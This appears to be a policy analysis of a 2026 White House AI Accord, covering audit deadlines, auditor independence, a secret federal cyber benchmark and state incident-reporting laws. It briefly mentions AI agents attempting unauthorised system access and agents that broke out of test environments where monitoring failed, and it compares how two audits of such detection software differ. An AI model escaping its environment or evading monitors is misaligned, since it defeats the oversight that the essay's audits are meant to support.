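Members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and set dates for some of the promises. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard published a Reuters summary of the White House's statement. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes more of the statement's wording on technical controls.

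| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls that monitor the models |
| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to apply. An experienced auditor might spot gaps in draft standards, but if it helps write them, it will later be judging its own work. The board committee may also meet before the auditor has had time to find anything.

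The phrase "minimum internal standards" leaves unclear whether the six companies will share one set or each write their own. The Accord says they will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which suggests they may eventually share one set. But the standards due in January concern the companies' controls, and two auditors could test the same control in different ways. None of the deadlines had passed by early December, so it was too soon to judge the audits.

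### Two companies that both pass

Suppose companies A and B each use software to detect when an AI agent tries to enter a computer system without permission. Each hires an auditor, and both auditors work carefully and honestly. The figures in this example are invented.

| | A's auditor | B's auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do staff deal with alerts promptly? | Does the software notice forbidden access? |
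| Access | Records and interviews | A working copy of the system |
| Test | 40 past alerts | 200 staged attempts |
| Pass mark | 95% handled within a day | 90% detected |
| Result | 40 of 40 (100%), pass | 184 of 200 (92%), pass |

An official who compared the percentages would think A's controls were better. But A's auditor looked only at alerts the software had raised, so the audit could not reveal any attempts the software had missed. The report would be the same even if A's software caught only 60% of attempts.

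B's report has weaknesses too. With 200 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 87% to 95%, so the true rate could be below the pass mark. B's auditor also didn't check whether anyone responds to the alerts.

If both auditors had used the same report form, the official would at least have seen that they asked different questions. To compare the companies, the official would need both auditors to run the same staged attempts and the same check on alerts. AEF-1, the independent evaluators' own standard, would not ensure this because it lets evaluators choose their own tests.

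Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly warns that two developers could meet the same commitment through audits of very different rigour. Her firm, Schellman, sells AI audits and would probably gain business if the rules favoured accredited auditors. Even so, her suggestion that a report should state what the auditor left out would have helped here, because A's report would have had to say that nobody tested the software for missed attempts.

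### Should the companies write the first standards?

The companies have much of the knowledge needed to write a good standard. Their engineers have watched their own agents break out of test environments and had to work out why the monitoring failed. National Law Review adds that a detailed government rule could soon be obsolete. The companies may also be faster. Their minimum standards are due four months after they signed the Accord, while the European committee has spent years on the standards for high-risk systems. Even a rough first version would give officials something specific to criticize.

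The obvious objection is that a company will write a standard it can already meet. If B knows that its software catches 92% of attempts, it has good reason to propose a pass mark of 90%. TechTarget's *Fears grow about big tech guiding U.S. AI policy* quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier on the Biden-era pledges. He complained that the leading companies were "making the rules" and argued that AI needs regulation like that for airlines and drug companies.

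An industry can supply the expertise while a public body keeps control of the rules, as with the railway accounts. National Law Review describes a possible version for AI, in which regulators would set minimum rules on matters such as auditors' independence and reporting, and leave many of the technical details to companies and evaluators. This looks like the most sensible division, provided officials can also require a few common tests.

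Cooperation between the companies also carries a legal risk. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that regular meetings to set standards may raise concerns under competition law. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" the development of AI. Fear of further lawsuits might lead the companies to write separate standards even if a common one would be more useful.

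### Who pays the auditor

Excise officers and nuclear inspectors worked for the authority, but under the Accord each company chooses and presumably pays its own auditor. An auditor that gives a company a failing result therefore risks losing the contract. A company could also keep the audit's scope narrow, or hire as its auditor the firm that designed its controls.

Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut. A-LIGN is an interested party too, since strict entry rules would keep out cheaper rivals. But the problem it describes is real. B's auditor had to build 200 test cases, while A's only had to read 40 records. If customers and officials treat both passes as equal, A gets the same benefit for less money.

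American public companies also choose and pay their financial auditors. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect and discipline the audit firms. The Accord has no equivalent, so nobody outside the company would routinely check whether an AI auditor had done the work properly.

Auditors also need enough access to test what a company tells them. MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* quotes Bill Wright of Everpure, a data storage company, who says that auditors need records of the training data, of how a model changed over time and of what it did once deployed. Everpure sells products for keeping such records, so it has an interest in the advice. Even so, it is hard to see how an auditor could confirm that a control works without records of what the model did once deployed.

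The choice of auditor may become political. According to Eastland, Trump officials had distrusted the groups best suited to reviewing advanced models because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. Companies that avoid those groups to please the administration may hire general audit firms that know a lot about internal controls but less about how models behave.

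### A federal test with a secret threshold

The government also has a programme for testing models, which began with Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers can choose to give federal agencies access to a new model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive it. These partners are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get a model before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order rules out using the programme to create a licensing requirement.

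The programme covers only models that reach a certain level of hacking ability on a classified benchmark. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets that level after consulting two other federal cybersecurity bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump adviser David Sacks said the order was meant for models that are a real step up in cyber capability, such as Anthropic's Mythos, not for every new version (CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*).

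The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework for these tests. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The document was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The public can read the executive order and see which agencies are involved, but cannot see the benchmark or the level a model has to reach.

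There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Developers could train a model to do badly on a published test, and the test questions might help hackers. A common government benchmark would also let officials compare models from different companies, which the Accord's audits may not allow. But the comparison would cover only hacking abilities, and only at companies that chose to take part.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that the models be assessed by research centres funded mainly by the government, which have security clearance and take no money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. An extra assessor would take time, and the review can last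 at most 30 days.

The order has no published criteria for choosing trusted partners either, although it gives the agencies a say in the choice. Tom's Hardware quotes an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who feared that officials could use such powers against companies in conflict with the administration. The Federation wants NIST to publish the criteria, which would make it easier to show that a decision was unfair.

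### What the states require

Unlike the federal measures, state laws can compel developers to report. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and place most of their duties on the largest companies.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Published document | Safety framework | Safety framework |
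| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Main recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries give officials some information about models that have not been released. How far the EU's AI Act applies to such models is disputed.

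A developer might have to report the same incident to California, New York and the European AI Office. Unless the three reports shared an identifying number, officials who pooled them could count the incident three times, much as European regulators could count one swap twice. Each law also defines an incident differently, so the developer might have to report it in one place and not another.

Illinois goes further and requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. California recently passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. Validation could help determine who is qualified, which the Accord leaves open, and companies might find it convenient to hire a validated auditor for both the Accord and state law. But two validated auditors could still ask different questions, as in the example above, unless the state also told them what to test.

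Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a national law that would cover risk management, company governance and independent evaluation. The White House's new "Super Intelligence Force", a group of senior officials, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February 2027, just after the companies' deadline for their minimum standards.
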